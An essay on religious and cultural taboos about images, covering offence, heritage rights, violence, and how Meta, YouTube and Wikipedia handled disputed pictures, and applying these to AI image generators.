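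*Taking Profound Offence Seriously* (Cohen-Almagor, 2020) argues that people cannot always choose not to be offended. Its main example is Skokie, a largely Jewish suburb of Chicago where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. In 1977 an American Nazi party announced an assembly there, and the courts sided with the Nazis. Survivors who stayed at home with the curtains drawn would still have known that men with swastikas were outside. Cohen-Almagor argues that people with such memories cannot realistically ignore the insult. He would restrict expression only when it does profound and direct damage to people's sensibilities and undermines their dignity, especially when the speaker intends this and the targets can't escape. A user who floods a mosque's social media page with degrading pictures could meet that standard, but someone who makes a devotional portrait for their own wall could not.

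### Injury to a relationship

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood thought both sides in the dispute over the Danish cartoons had misdescribed the injury. Her *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (2009) reports conversations with devout Muslims who condemned the violent protests but felt personally bereaved. A man in his sixties in Cairo told her he would have felt less wounded if the cartoonists had ridiculed his own parents.

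Mahmood explains that such Muslims try to eat, dress, sleep, walk and speak as Muhammad did, more out of love than obedience. Their relationship with him becomes part of who they are, so an insult to him shakes them as well as breaking a rule they accept. To describe this relationship, she borrows the Greek word *schesis*, which Aristotle used for a kind of relation and Byzantine defenders of icons later used for the living bond between an image and its subject. She argues that secular critics missed this injury because they assumed that religion is a set of beliefs a person chooses and that a picture is only a sign.

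This supports restraint only if we add the premise that people should avoid inflicting such injuries without good reason. Mahmood hoped the majority's ethical sensibilities would change, and she argued against using the law.

She writes that the cartoons offended many Muslims because they degraded someone the viewer loved, not because they broke a ban on making images. A mocking poem degrades Muhammad without any picture, so her argument supports restraint about ridicule. It gives hardly any support to a rule against depicting him at all, because a reverent miniature does not degrade him.

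An essay on The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion and secularism, objects that Europeans understand this kind of injury perfectly well. A British court fined a Muslim protester £50 for burning poppies at a Remembrance Day ceremony, after a soldier's grandson testified that he "felt sick inside". The essay suggests that when Europeans fail to sympathise with Muslims, hostility to Muslims may be a better explanation than a secular inability to understand religion.

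The second, stronger objection is that even if a picture hurts people, it does not follow that everyone owes them restraint. The Danish newspaper's editors knew the cartoons would hurt, and published them partly for that reason. The essay argues that obligations depend on who is speaking and where, so a government minister, a schoolteacher, a novelist and a guest in someone's home have different duties. It also argues that a Swiss political poster showing minarets as missiles was more aggressive than the cartoons, because Muslims had to walk past the poster on walls and bus stops, while readers had to open a newspaper to find the cartoons.

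A defender of Mahmood can accept all this and still argue that an image generator's developer has more reason for restraint than a cartoonist, because the company has no satirical point of its own to make and sells its service to Muslims as well as to their critics. However, some of the company's users may be cartoonists who do have a satirical point to make.

The argument also applies beyond Islam. Urbanski (2022), in *Disputes Around Offending Pictures of Muhammad and the Virgin Mary*, finds that Polish Catholics have a comparable attachment to Mary. If Mahmood's reasons led a company to refuse to ridicule Muhammad, it would also have to refuse to ridicule Mary, while continuing to draw her for the many Catholics who pray before her image.

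### Control over heritage

A group can have a claim over its heritage even if no one feels hurt. Article 31 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, expressly including designs and visual arts (United Nations, 2008). If control includes the power to refuse outsiders, an outsider should have the group's consent to generate a picture that reproduces its ceremonial design. Without it, the group loses some of its control even if it never learns about the picture.

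Other parts of the Declaration support this reading. Under Article 11, states are to provide redress when someone takes a people's cultural or spiritual property without their free, prior and informed consent, or in violation of their laws and customs. The preamble connects these rights to colonisation and dispossession, which helps explain why a small Indigenous people has a claim that a large and powerful nation may lack.

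But the Declaration addresses states, not software companies or their users, and it describes itself as "a standard of achievement". Article 46 requires that the exercise of these rights respect everyone's human rights, so an outside artist's freedom of expression still counts. These points limit Article 31's legal force more than its moral force, since a company can accept the principle without waiting for a government to enforce it.

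A deeper objection is that copying the pattern on a carved shield, unlike stealing the shield, takes nothing from its owners. Do Vale Vales, in *Appropriation and restitution of Indigenous peoples’ intangible heritage*, accepts that people can share intangible heritage without using it up, but replies that a community can lose and regain control of it. The reply is especially convincing where secrecy matters. A detailed picture of a sacred site at Uluru doesn't damage the rock, but it shows strangers what Anangu law reserves for particular people, and nobody can make those strangers forget it. The objection is stronger for a pattern that people wear at public festivals.

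Philosophers of art have looked for a reason that also covers the public patterns. C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl proposed that a group's shared practices can be intimate, like a couple's pet names, so outsiders may do wrong by using them against the group's wishes. Carnegy-Arbuthnott agrees that people often make such claims in the form "don't use that, because I say so", but denies that intimacy gives a group exclusive control. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, argues that a group can be wrong about whether anyone has breached its intimacy. Young (2021), in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts*, rejects both the intimacy argument and the argument that appropriation is wrong because it adds to the oppression of disadvantaged cultures. Developers should not treat the intimacy argument as settled, but the claim about secret knowledge doesn't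 depend on it.

Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* warns about essentialism, the assumption that all members of a culture share a fixed core. Article 33 of the Declaration gives peoples the right to determine their own membership and institutions. That settles who should decide in principle, but a company may still receive contradictory letters from two organisations that both claim to represent the same people.

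Article 31 suits taboos on depicting sacred sites and ceremonial markings. It fits a dead singer's portrait less well, since her face isn't traditional knowledge and the complaint comes from her relatives. It gives no general support to the Muslim or Sikh restrictions, because the Declaration protects Indigenous peoples, not religions as such.

### The risk of violence

In January 2015 gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on Charlie Hebdo's office in Paris. Anyone thinking of publishing a picture of Muhammad has to consider the risk of more killings. If a picture is likely to lead to deaths, and is worth less than the lives lost, a responsible person won't publish it, whether or not they respect the taboo.

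The obvious weakness of dropping a picture because someone might kill over it is that other groups learn that violence works. In 2009 Yale University Press removed the Danish cartoons from a scholarly book about them, after experts it consulted warned of bloodshed. It also removed older pictures of Muhammad, including an Ottoman print, so the fear of attacks over mockery also kept out devotional art made for Muslims. Resistance to threats can be just as indiscriminate. Mahmood notes that when the Danish police arrested men in 2008 over an alleged plot to kill one of the cartoonists, newspapers reprinted his drawing, including some that had refused to publish it the first time.

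Defenders of restraint can reply that the killers' guilt doesn't cancel everyone else's responsibilities. An editor who knows that publishing a picture may get embassy staff killed this week can't ignore them just because somebody else would be the murderer, and it would be odd to publish it then to prove a point about incentives. But this reply justifies only a delay in response to a specific and credible threat, not a permanent rule, and it hardly applies to a picture that a user generates and never publishes.

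Accommodating a taboo because of the risk of violence also insults the people who hold it. Mahmood found that long evenings of worship in Egyptian mosques were a far more common response to the cartoons than riots. The Spectator's *The Islamic case for a free press* quotes a young Muslim who was more offended by the riots than by the cartoons. And a company that acted only on the risk of violence would do nothing for Anangu, who make their requests politely.

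### The case against restraint

Flemming Rose, the editor who commissioned the Danish cartoons, wrote that a believer who demands that he observe a taboo in public is "not asking for my respect, but for my submission". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Righteous Blasphemy* quotes him with approval and argues that people should sometimes mock religion, as well as being free to. Malik (2017), in *Thou Shalt Not Give Offence*, criticises the idea that people in a plural society must limit how far they attack each other's fundamental beliefs. An extract from his book in Butterflies and Wheels' *Reinventing the Sacred for a Godless Age* describes the modern argument against offensive speech as a secular version of blasphemy.

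Rose is right about demands that come with penalties but less convincing about requests. A visitor who takes off their shoes in a mosque hasn't submitted to Islam, and a photographer who follows the Anangu request hasn't adopted Anangu religion. Both have done someone a favour and given up little. Satire is different because a cartoonist who stops criticising religious authority gives up the purpose of the work.

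Restraint also greatly limits scholarship. Smarthistory notes that art historians routinely show sacred objects from many traditions to audiences who would never have seen them in their original settings. Some of these objects were meant to be seen only by certain believers at certain times of year. A class that avoided everything some believers restrict would miss much of the world's religious art.

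Restraint can harm people inside the community as well. A Shia artist who wants to paint Muhammad, a Sikh animator who wants to teach children about the Gurus and a former Muslim who wants to ridicule the religion they left all depend on others not enforcing the stricter view. Outsiders who defer to "the community" generally defer to whoever speaks for it, who is rarely a dissenter. The essay on The Immanent Frame adds that Muslim minorities also have reason to want strong protection for speech, because they preach, protest against Western governments and condemn sexual behaviour they consider sinful, and officials are quick to call their speech dangerous.

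Finally, companies tend to defer to powerful groups. Pictures of Muhammad have led to boycotts, diplomatic protests and murders, so companies have thought about them. Few companies have faced similar pressure from a bereaved family in Arnhem Land. A developer who waits for complaints will protect large, organised or frightening groups and overlook small ones. This is a serious objection to how companies choose which taboos to observe, but it doesn't show that they should observe none. A developer could answer it by applying the same tests to every request, whether it comes from a family or a government.

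### Five requests

The arguments often give different answers about pictures that a simple rule would treat alike.

| Request | For restraint | Against restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A reverent Muhammad in the style of a Persian miniature | Some Muslims believe that no one may make it | Other Muslims welcome such pictures, and it insults nobody |
| A mocking Muhammad | Mahmood's injury applies in full, and the insult may be deliberate | Satire of religion has political value |
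| A reproduction of a historical Muhammad for a class | Some students may object | It is evidence, and nobody makes a new image |
| A recently dead person's portrait, for a stranger | Relatives have a personal complaint | The stranger may be a journalist or an admirer |
| The same portrait, for a relative | Other relatives may still be in mourning | The user is grieving too |

The mocking picture does more injury than the reverent one, but it may also say something that its maker could not say otherwise. The reverent picture does little injury, but it also has little value for a user who is merely curious. The strongest defence of a mocking picture is that it criticises a specific target. A cartoon that criticises clerics for ordering a killing does this, while a picture of Muhammad with a pig's body is mostly abuse.

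The Hamline dispute suggests that showing a class a reproduction of the actual painting is the most defensible use. It passes nearly all of Feinberg's tests because it has educational value, the teacher has no spiteful motive, and students who are warned can avoid it.

A stranger and a dead person's daughter could request identical portraits of that person. The stranger's curiosity rarely outweighs the family's distress during mourning. The daughter has a much stronger interest, but she doesn't necessarily have the family's permission, and her brother may not be ready to see the picture.

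### When a machine draws

A norm against making images applies to whoever makes them, so if a generator draws a forbidden figure, someone has to decide who made it. The software can hardly have a religious duty, which leaves the user who asked for the picture, the company that built and runs the system, and any business that put the system into a product.

Sultan Murad III commissioned the *Siyer-i Nebi* but did not paint its pictures. A jurist who objected to them could reasonably have blamed both the patron and the painters. The user of an image generator resembles the patron, and the developer resembles the head of the workshop. How much responsibility each bears depends on the request. If a user asks for "a wise man teaching in the desert" and receives a labelled portrait of Muhammad, the developer bears almost all of the responsibility. If a user uploads a sketch of Muhammad and asks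 for better shading, the user bears most of it.

A rule that applies only to members of the community could bind a Muslim user but not a secular company, while a rule that no one may make the image would bind both.

Copyright law is a poor guide to this question. Okely explains that in Australia an image without a human author's "independent intellectual effort" probably has no copyright. A picture can therefore have no legal author even though two parties knowingly caused it to exist. The rule also disappoints Indigenous groups, because it means that a generated picture containing their heritage has no copyright.

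The scale of image generation affects some of the arguments more than others. Suppose one in every million images made with OpenAI's tools showed a figure whom some community forbids anyone to depict. At 4 billion images a week, that would be 4,000 pictures a week. Someone who objects to the making of such images would consider each one a separate wrong. If users publish the pictures, the number also matters to someone who objects only to seeing them, because more pictures are harder to avoid.

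The scale of copying matters particularly for heritage claims. In *The Evolution of Cultural Heritage Ethics via Human Rights Norms*, written before image generators existed, Coombe and Aylwin (2014) observed that digital technology heightened worries about appropriation because it could reproduce cultural forms at unprecedented speed. Brown (2009) noted that digital media carry traditional knowledge to powerful outsiders, but also help small communities reach a global audience. A painter who copies a sacred design produces a limited number of paintings, whereas a model that has learned the design can supply it to anyone who asks, which is more people than the community can negotiate with.

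Restraint also does more harm at scale, because a generator that declines to draw Muhammad affects every Shia believer, historian and satirist who uses it, while a painter who declines affects one customer.

### Declining and forbidding

In 2014 a bakery in Northern Ireland declined to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The UK Supreme Court found in 2018 that the owners had objected to the message and not to the customer, and that the law could not make them express it. The customer got his cake from another baker, and their refusal did not stop anyone from supporting gay marriage.

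Declining to make a picture is morally different from forbidding others to make it, even when the reason is the same. Someone who declines withholds their own help, while someone who forbids claims authority over what others do and usually threatens a penalty. A person can decline without believing that others do wrong by making the picture. Freedom of expression protects a user's right to draw Muhammad, but it does not ordinarily give them a right to another person's labour.

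Whether a developer can use this defence depends on whether an image generator is more like an artist or a pencil. Nobody would fault an illustrator for turning down a commission, but a pencil that refused to draw certain figures would seem like censorship by its manufacturer. A generator invents faces, poses and backgrounds, as an illustrator does, but people use it for every purpose, as they use a pencil. The more the company contributes to a picture, the better its claim to be declining to make it. When the user supplies the drawing and asks only for a small correction, a refusal is closer to forbidding the picture.

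When one generator among many refuses a request, users are free to use another. If every major generator adopts the same refusal, or if one company's model is built into most phones and office software, the effect may approach a ban, although no single company intended one. A company that suspends users' accounts for asking goes beyond declining and penalises them.

### Moral reasons, company rules and laws

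A good moral reason for a person not to draw a picture may not justify a company rule against it, and is even less likely to justify a law. Someone who knows the family can judge when a portrait of the dead would be welcome, but a company has to write a rule that works for millions of strangers and enforce it with filters that make mistakes. The company should therefore have a stronger reason for its rule than that some people would prefer the picture not to exist. But because it is only declining to make the picture, not outlawing it, it doesn't need to prove that the picture does serious harm.

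A law takes away everybody's alternatives, so it needs the strongest justification. McNaron points out that societies leave some wrongs legal, such as lying and breaking promises. Mahmood warns minorities who hope the law will protect them that courts that protect religious feelings in the name of public order will tend to protect the majority's feelings. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics, partly because Catholics were the overwhelming majority in Tyrol.

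These standards give different results for different pictures. If a picture mocks Muhammad, the user has a moral reason to consider who will be hurt, a company may choose not to supply crude abuse, and a legislature should not restrict the picture unless someone uses it to harass or threaten people. If a stranger wants a portrait of someone who died last week, the moral reason to consider who will be hurt is strong and a temporary company rule is sensible, but a criminal ban would also cover obituaries and tributes.

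A secret ceremonial design has the best claim to legal protection. A contributor to Aesthetics for Birds (2018), a blog about the philosophy of art, considers cultural appropriation a question for law because it concerns what people may rightfully take, not only offence. Article 31 also calls for state action. A law protecting secret designs could give a community a remedy against a company that sells them, without making anyone's feelings the test of what others may draw.

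## What Meta, YouTube and Wikipedia did about disputed images

Websites that host pictures had to choose defaults for disputed images years before image generators did. Meta wrote one rule for the whole world and let its specialists make exceptions. YouTube kept a video online but blocked it in particular countries. Wikipedia kept its paintings of Muhammad. It also planned a tool to let each reader hide them, but abandoned it after its volunteers protested.

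### Meta's rule on nudity

Meta tells users that it has "the same policies around the world, for everyone on Facebook". One of them, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, bans images that show a woman's nipples unless she is breastfeeding or protesting. It allows some other images with a warning label or an age limit, including medical pictures, works of art and images of famine or war crimes. Meta says it restricts nudity mainly to keep out sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, and to spare users who are sensitive to nudity, "particularly due to cultural background or age".

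Acting on the second reason makes some communities' norm about pictures a rule for everyone. Himba women in northern Namibia ordinarily go bare-chested. Experts told the Oversight Board that the Himba do not consider this inappropriate or inherently sexual, and that body paint and adornment signify a connection to their ancestors. The Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest in Brazil and Venezuela do not see nudity as inherently sexual either. A rule that shields viewers in one country from unwelcome nudity therefore also removes pictures of daily life in another.

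The published rule has no exception for such dress, but Meta's specialists can keep a post online in two ways. Under the newsworthiness allowance, they weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. Or they can apply the "spirit of the policy" allowance, which Meta also used to remove the Iranian make-up video. Under confidential guidelines for this allowance, they should consider whether the nudity is customary and socially acceptable within a group. The reviewers who handle most posts can't grant either allowance.

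In June 2025 the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) ruled on four posts.

| Post | What Meta did | The Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of two Himba women, posted on Instagram by an apparent tourist | A classifier removed it and a human reviewer confirmed the removal | Restore it |
| Instagram video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women behind him | A reviewer removed it after a classifier had flagged it twice | Restore it |
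| Picture of Yanomami women in a Brazilian political party's Instagram post about illegal mining | A reviewer removed it, then specialists restored it as newsworthy | Leave it up |
| Picture of a woman, apparently from Ethiopia's Karo people, on a German newspaper's Facebook page, illustrating an article about Maya parenting | Two reviewers found a violation, but specialists left it up under the spirit of the policy | Remove it |

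### Who had consented

Meta's judgements about consent depended largely on who had posted the picture. It refused to make an exception for the Himba posts because private individuals from outside the community had shared them, mostly for personal purposes, and there was no sign that the women had agreed. It also saw a greater risk that viewers would sexualise the women. Because the Karo picture was a newspaper's photograph, Meta reasoned that the woman had probably consented and understood that others would see it. It found no sign that the Yanomami women would have consented, so it relied on the public interest in a political party's post about mining on their land.

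The Board noted that the two Himba women were close to the camera and looking straight at it, and that the post also included photographs of them with the person who had shared it. The dancers seemed to be giving a public performance, filmed at close range. The Board concluded that both posts contained enough signs of implied consent and that Meta had not followed its own guidelines, which focus on custom.

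The Board's reasoning has a gap, because it accepted that agreeing to a photograph does not always mean agreeing to its distribution, yet told Meta to infer consent when a picture reflects a people's customs, particularly when members of that people have shared it. A woman who poses for a visitor outside her home may not expect strangers on several continents to see the photograph. But tourists also post many photographs of clothed people without proof of consent, and Meta's nudity rule does not cover those. Treating photographs of the Himba women more strictly makes sense only if their dress is more private than other people's, and the Himba do not see it that way.

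The Karo picture divided the Board. The majority thought a news outlet would probably have known the woman was not Maya, and that it had chosen an unrelated nude image. The Maya have no tradition of nudity with cultural or spiritual significance, so the picture misrepresented both the subject of the article and the woman's own practice. The majority held that this harmed her privacy and dignity, even if she had agreed to the photograph.

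A minority would have left the post up. It regarded the mix-up as a minor mistake by a third party and saw no evidence of bad motives. The woman's dress was normal among the Karo, who had often allowed photographs, and the picture showed no Maya people whose privacy could be at stake. The minority has the better argument about privacy, because a wrong caption reveals nothing new about the woman, but the majority is more persuasive about representation. The newspaper gained attention from her body in an article that had nothing to do with her people, and correcting the error would have left no reason to include the picture.

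### Who got the exceptions

The two posts that Meta kept online came from accounts in its cross-check programme, which gives selected users extra review to prevent mistakes. The Brazilian party also appealed through a personal contact at Meta. The two people who posted Himba content appealed through the normal process and lost. Meta acknowledged to the Board that granting exceptions only through specialists can lead to unequal enforcement.

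None of these four accounts belonged to the women in the pictures, so the cases directly show only how the rule affects outsiders who post pictures of Indigenous dress. The Board relied on experts for the effect on Indigenous users, and they reported that some Indigenous women share such images to tell their own stories accurately and pass on traditions. Meta's rule bans those pictures too. A Himba woman with few followers and no contact at Meta would have as little chance of an exception as the tourist had.

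The Board also questioned whether protecting sensitive viewers justified the restriction. It cited the UN Human Rights Committee, which has warned governments that limits on expression to protect morals must not be based on a single tradition. The Board therefore gave more weight to the privacy of the women shown. Some members rejected "community sensitivity" as a justification unless Meta could show that it was protecting public morals.

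The Board recommended that Meta publish its exception for bare-chested Indigenous women. The exception would apply where the nudity reflects socially accepted custom and belief and the post does not misrepresent them. A picture would no longer have to be newsworthy or educational to stay online. Only specialists would apply the exception, but the Board suggested that ordinary reviewers could use hashtags, location tags, body paint or jewellery to decide which posts to send them. The Board also proposed ways for Indigenous communities to ask Meta to restore or remove a picture.

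A published exception would at least tell users what to argue in an appeal. But if only specialists can apply it, much of the inequality the Board criticised remains, because most users depend on an ordinary reviewer to notice that a post should be referred to them. The Board acknowledged this weakness but thought assessing custom and context was too difficult for reviewers working quickly.

In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta agreed to restore the Himba posts and remove the Karo picture, but it promised only to "explore updates" to the published rule. In March 2026, the appendix to Meta's half-yearly progress report, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), listed both an exception for Indigenous dress and a public explanation of the spirit-of-the-policy allowance as still in progress. The Board had requested that explanation in an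 earlier case. In late October 2026, sixteen months after the decision, Meta's nudity rule still had no exception for Indigenous dress.

A single rule treats users everywhere the same, and it protects a woman whose picture someone has shared without her consent, wherever the viewer lives. But whoever writes the rule must choose whose idea of an ordinary picture to follow, and everyone else has to ask for an exception.

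### YouTube's country blocks

Blocking by country, or geoblocking, seems to avoid that choice. Its best-known test on a depiction of Muhammad began in July 2012, when an Egyptian-born Christian living in California posted a 14-minute trailer for *Innocence of Muslims* on YouTube. In the film, an actor played Muhammad as a womaniser and a child abuser. Few people noticed until September, when a version dubbed into Arabic appeared and an Egyptian television channel showed extracts.

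On 11 September protesters climbed the walls of the US embassy in Cairo. That night, attackers in Benghazi, Libya, killed the US ambassador and three other Americans, although how far the video motivated them was long disputed. The next day YouTube blocked the video in Egypt and Libya, though no court had ordered it to. Google, which owns YouTube, called the video "clearly within our guidelines" but said it was restricting access temporarily because of the "very difficult situation" in the two countries. When the White House asked YouTube to review whether the video complied with its terms, Google left it up elsewhere.

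Google instead cited local law when it blocked the video in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and several other countries. It later reported inquiries about the video from 20 governments. A company can block a video because of danger without judging whether the complaint is justified, and it should lift the block when the danger passes. A block based on law can last as long as the law does, and the company ends up enforcing a blasphemy ban that it might consider unjust.

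Google had no local version of YouTube in Pakistan and did not block the video there, so on 17 September the government blocked the whole site. Four days later about twenty people died during protests in Pakistani cities. Afghanistan blocked YouTube until December and Bangladesh until the following June. Pakistan's ban lasted until January 2016, after Google had launched a local version. The Pakistani regulator said it could now ask Google to block offending material inside the country, and YouTube said it would review such requests.

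Pakistani teachers, musicians and students had by then gone more than three years without YouTube because of one trailer. This is the strongest argument for geoblocking, since a narrow block can keep the rest of a site available. But governments also learned that blocking a whole service can eventually win concessions from a company. Even the narrow block did not satisfy everyone in Egypt, where in 2018 the highest administrative court upheld an order to block all of YouTube for a month over the film.

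Nobody can tell whether the blocks in Egypt and Libya saved lives. Egyptians had already seen extracts on television, and copies were spreading elsewhere online. Many protesters objected to the video's existence, which blocking it did not change. The block did prevent Egyptians from checking what the protests were about. Journalists in Cairo and members of Egypt's Coptic minority, whom some people blamed for the film, lost access along with the people the film had insulted.

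Blocking by country also matches communities poorly. The block on the trailer applied to atheists in Jakarta but not to devout Muslims in Birmingham. The match is much worse for a small people. Blocking a dead singer's portrait throughout Australia to spare one family would hide it from some 27 million people, and a niece studying in London could still see it.

The only successful demand to remove the film worldwide came from someone who appeared in it. The actress Cindy Lee Garcia had taken a small part in what she believed was a desert adventure film, and the makers dubbed a line about Muhammad over her voice. She received death threats. In February 2014 a US appeals court accepted that she might own the copyright in her five-second performance and ordered Google to take the film down everywhere. The court later allowed versions without her, and a larger panel overturned the order in May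 2015. Her copyright claim was weak, but people of any religion or none could understand her complaint, because the dubbing had endangered her by making her appear to say something she hadn't said.

Companies still use country blocks in this way. Meta first checks a reported post against its own worldwide rules and removes it everywhere if it breaks them. If the post breaks only a local law, Meta can restrict it in that country. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some posts by Grok after prosecutors accused it of insulting President Erdoğan, the founder of the republic and religious values. The posts were text, but the case shows why blocking specific posts is a difficult remedy to apply to a generator, which can write similar ones the next day.

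### Wikipedia's paintings of Muhammad

In December 2007 a Pakistani programmer living in Glasgow started a petition asking Wikipedia to remove its pictures of Muhammad, including those showing his face blank or veiled. It collected well over 100,000 signatures in just over two months, according to *Petition seeks to remove images of Muhammad*, a report in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost. Some signatures were duplicates, and some comments disagreed with the request. A petition in favour of the pictures had about 300 signatures. The editors kept the paintings and posted answers to common questions on the article's discussion page.

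Even then, Wikipedia's practice varied by language edition, because each edition's editors make their own decisions. One of the disputed paintings appeared in 37 editions, including the Persian one, while the Arabic and Turkish editions illustrated the article only with calligraphy of Muhammad's name. Dividing decisions by language often matches culture better than dividing them by country would, and readers remain free to open another edition. However, it does little for minorities within a language, since a Muslim who reads only English sees whatever the English edition's editors prefer.

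English Wikipedia's editors found a different compromise for Bahá'u'lláh, the founder of the Bahá'í faith. Bahá'ís avoid displaying his image except in a context of veneration. The editors put his photograph at the bottom of the article, with a note near the top so that readers could stop before they reached it. This barely inconveniences other readers, but it works less well for an article with several pictures that illustrate different parts of the text.

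Arguments about the Muhammad article continued, and early in 2012 they reached the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on editors' conduct. The Signpost reported that the committee banned one editor and reminded the others that the slogan "Wikipedia is not censored" is often "the beginning, not the end" of a good analysis. On this view, whether a picture belongs in an article depends on what it teaches the reader. The committee had no authority to decide that itself, so it voted 6 to 4 to ask the community to reach a lasting consensus.

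The discussion opened on 20 March 2012 and ran for a month. *Controversial content saga continues* (Eissfeldt and Bayer, 2012) described the discussion's ten questions about how to balance Wikipedia's policies with a view widespread in Islam. Three administrators who had not taken part in the dispute were to assess the consensus. As a result of the discussion, the paintings stayed in the article, and readers did not have to click through a cover to see them.

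English Wikipedia's article on Muhammad still opens with calligraphy of his name and shows historical paintings further down, some with his face visible. The discussion page explains that some Muslim communities prohibit such pictures, that others do not, and that Wikipedia does not follow religious prohibitions. It also explains how readers can hide the pictures on their own screens, but this requires an account or some technical confidence, which most readers arriving from a search engine do not have.

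In February 2023 Pakistan blocked all of Wikipedia for several days because the site had not removed material that the country's regulator considered blasphemous. The prime minister ordered the site restored after ministers advised him that blocking all of it was not a suitable way to restrict some of its content.

### The image filter that nobody got to use

Wikipedia nearly adopted a simpler way to hide pictures, a filter that grew out of a dispute about sexual images. In 2010 Wikipedia's estranged co-founder Larry Sanger accused its picture archive of hosting child pornography, and Fox News contacted companies that had donated to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. *The Dispute over Filtering "Indecent" Images in Wikipedia* (Roessing, 2013) recounts that the Foundation then commissioned a study of sexual, violent and sacred images. The researchers paid most attention to sexual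 images and considered the archive's category for "female toplessness" especially problematic, so photographs of Himba women could have been among the first hidden by a filter.

In May 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation's board asked its staff to build a filter that readers could switch on without changing what anyone else saw. A reader would choose categories to hide, such as sexually explicit images, violence or medical pictures, and could reveal any hidden picture with a click. Early plans mentioned a possible category for images of Muhammad.

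In August, the Foundation held a vote that asked people to rate the importance of several features of the filter from 0 to 10, but not whether to build it. About 24,000 people took part. They rated the importance of offering the filter at 5.7 on average, with a median of 6. The most common rating was 10 (4,791 votes), followed by 0 (3,763). Voters cared more that readers could reverse their choice (9.3 on average) and that the filter would be culturally neutral (7.4). The Signpost's *Personal image filter referendum highlights polarization* (2011) reported criticism from people who could not see how to vote against the whole idea.

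Several language communities therefore held their own polls. According to German Wikipedia's *Implementation of personal image filter* (2011), 357 of 414 voters, or 86%, rejected the filter. The Signpost (2011) calculated that they made up about 35% of that edition's core community. Roessing reports votes of 63 to 15 against the filter in the French poll and 74 to 19 in the Spanish one. These smaller polls attracted the most active editors, who were much more hostile to the filter than the voters in the worldwide ballot.

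The German editors' best argument was that volunteers would have to decide which pictures were offensive, and no single set of labels could suit all readers because offence varies with culture. They also feared that schools or governments could use the labels to block pictures for people who had not chosen to hide them, and cited the American Library Association's description of such labels as a "censor's tool". They thought a special category for Muhammad would breach the encyclopedia's religious neutrality.

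Defenders of the filter replied that readers would choose it freely and could switch it off at any time. They hoped it would attract people who avoided Wikipedia and reduce the pressure to delete pictures for everyone. One reader of The Signpost pointed out that a Muslim who wanted to edit the article on Muhammad had to either ignore his faith or turn off every image on the site.

The objection to labelling is convincing for a category such as "offensive", but much less so for "paintings of Muhammad", which describes what a picture shows. Editors already sort pictures by subject. The worry about neutrality is harder to answer, because choosing which religions get their own filter is a judgement. A filter that let readers hide any existing subject category would have avoided most of that judgement, though it would have been harder to use.

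The protests grew during the autumn. More than 150 German editors put a picture of a white paper bag on their user pages, and some proposed a separate copy of the German encyclopedia without a filter. On 28 October the Foundation's director, Sue Gardner, repeated that she had dropped the category-based design and would not impose a filter on the Germans against their will (The Signpost, 2011). *Sue Gardner tackles the funds* (Eissfeldt, Resident Mario and Townsend, 2012) reported in March that two trustees now thought the board had been wrong to adopt its resolution. In July 2012 the board withdrew its request for the filter but kept its general principles on controversial content (Eissfeldt and Rcsprinter123, 2012, *WMF enacts reforms at Wikimania; main page redesign; 4 millionth article milestone*).

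Since the Foundation never built the filter, nobody knows how many Muslims would have used it or whether schools would have abused it. The votes do not show this either. The filter was meant for readers, but only registered editors with at least ten contributions, software developers and people connected with the Foundation could vote in the worldwide ballot. Most people who signed the petition against the pictures of Muhammad were probably readers who could not vote.

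The filter would not have satisfied all of the petitioners. Roessing points to research on the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. Critics who want to protect others from a picture gain nothing from a filter that hides it only from themselves. Nor would it have satisfied a Muslim who believes that nobody should look at pictures of Muhammad, though it would have been close to ideal for one who prefers not to see them.

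### From hosting a picture to making one

A website receives a finished picture with a history, while a generator receives a request for a picture that does not exist yet. This difference affects all three devices.

Meta's specialists could examine the Himba women's gaze, the other photographs in the post and the account that had shared them. A user who types "Himba women outside a house at sunset" provides no such evidence. An invented scene also has no real subjects who need to consent, so the best reason for Meta's caution does not apply. The Board's other condition, that the picture should not misrepresent the custom, becomes more important. A model that blends different peoples could easily draw a Maya mother bare-chested, repeating the newspaper's mistake, and there would be no photo agency records to check the image against.

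An exception for Indigenous dress also creates a loophole for a generator, because someone who wants sexual images could add the word "Himba" to a request that the system would otherwise refuse. A developer can limit the exception to everyday scenes and check the finished picture for sexual poses. That check has to be automated, because users expect a picture within seconds and case-by-case review by specialists, as at Meta, would be too slow. Meta's nudity rule covers AI-generated images as well as photographs, so Instagram could still remove an accurate picture of Himba dress that the generator was right to allow.

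Wrongly refusing a request does less damage than wrongly deleting a post, because the user can rephrase the request or try another system, and no existing record disappears. A generator can also ask the user a question before drawing anything. It is therefore reasonable to publish exceptions and apply them generously where no real person appears.

Geoblocking is much less useful for generating images than for hosting them. YouTube blocked viewers in Egypt, where the people it wanted to shield mostly were. A generator can only block the person making the request. If it refuses to draw Muhammad for users in Pakistan, a user in Canada can still make the picture and post it where Pakistanis will see it. X's country limits on swimwear pictures have the same flaw. A country block can keep a company within local law, and it reduces the number of forbidden pictures people make there, which matters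 to someone who objects to the making. But it does little to protect viewers or the people depicted.

Of these measures, letting viewers hide images changes the most when applied to image generators. On Wikipedia, readers might come across a painting of Muhammad while looking up the history of Mecca. A user who asks a generator for his portrait hardly needs protection from it, so the risk comes from vague requests. For example, a user who asks for "the beginnings of Islam" might receive an image of a bearded man in a green turban that they would never have wanted to see.

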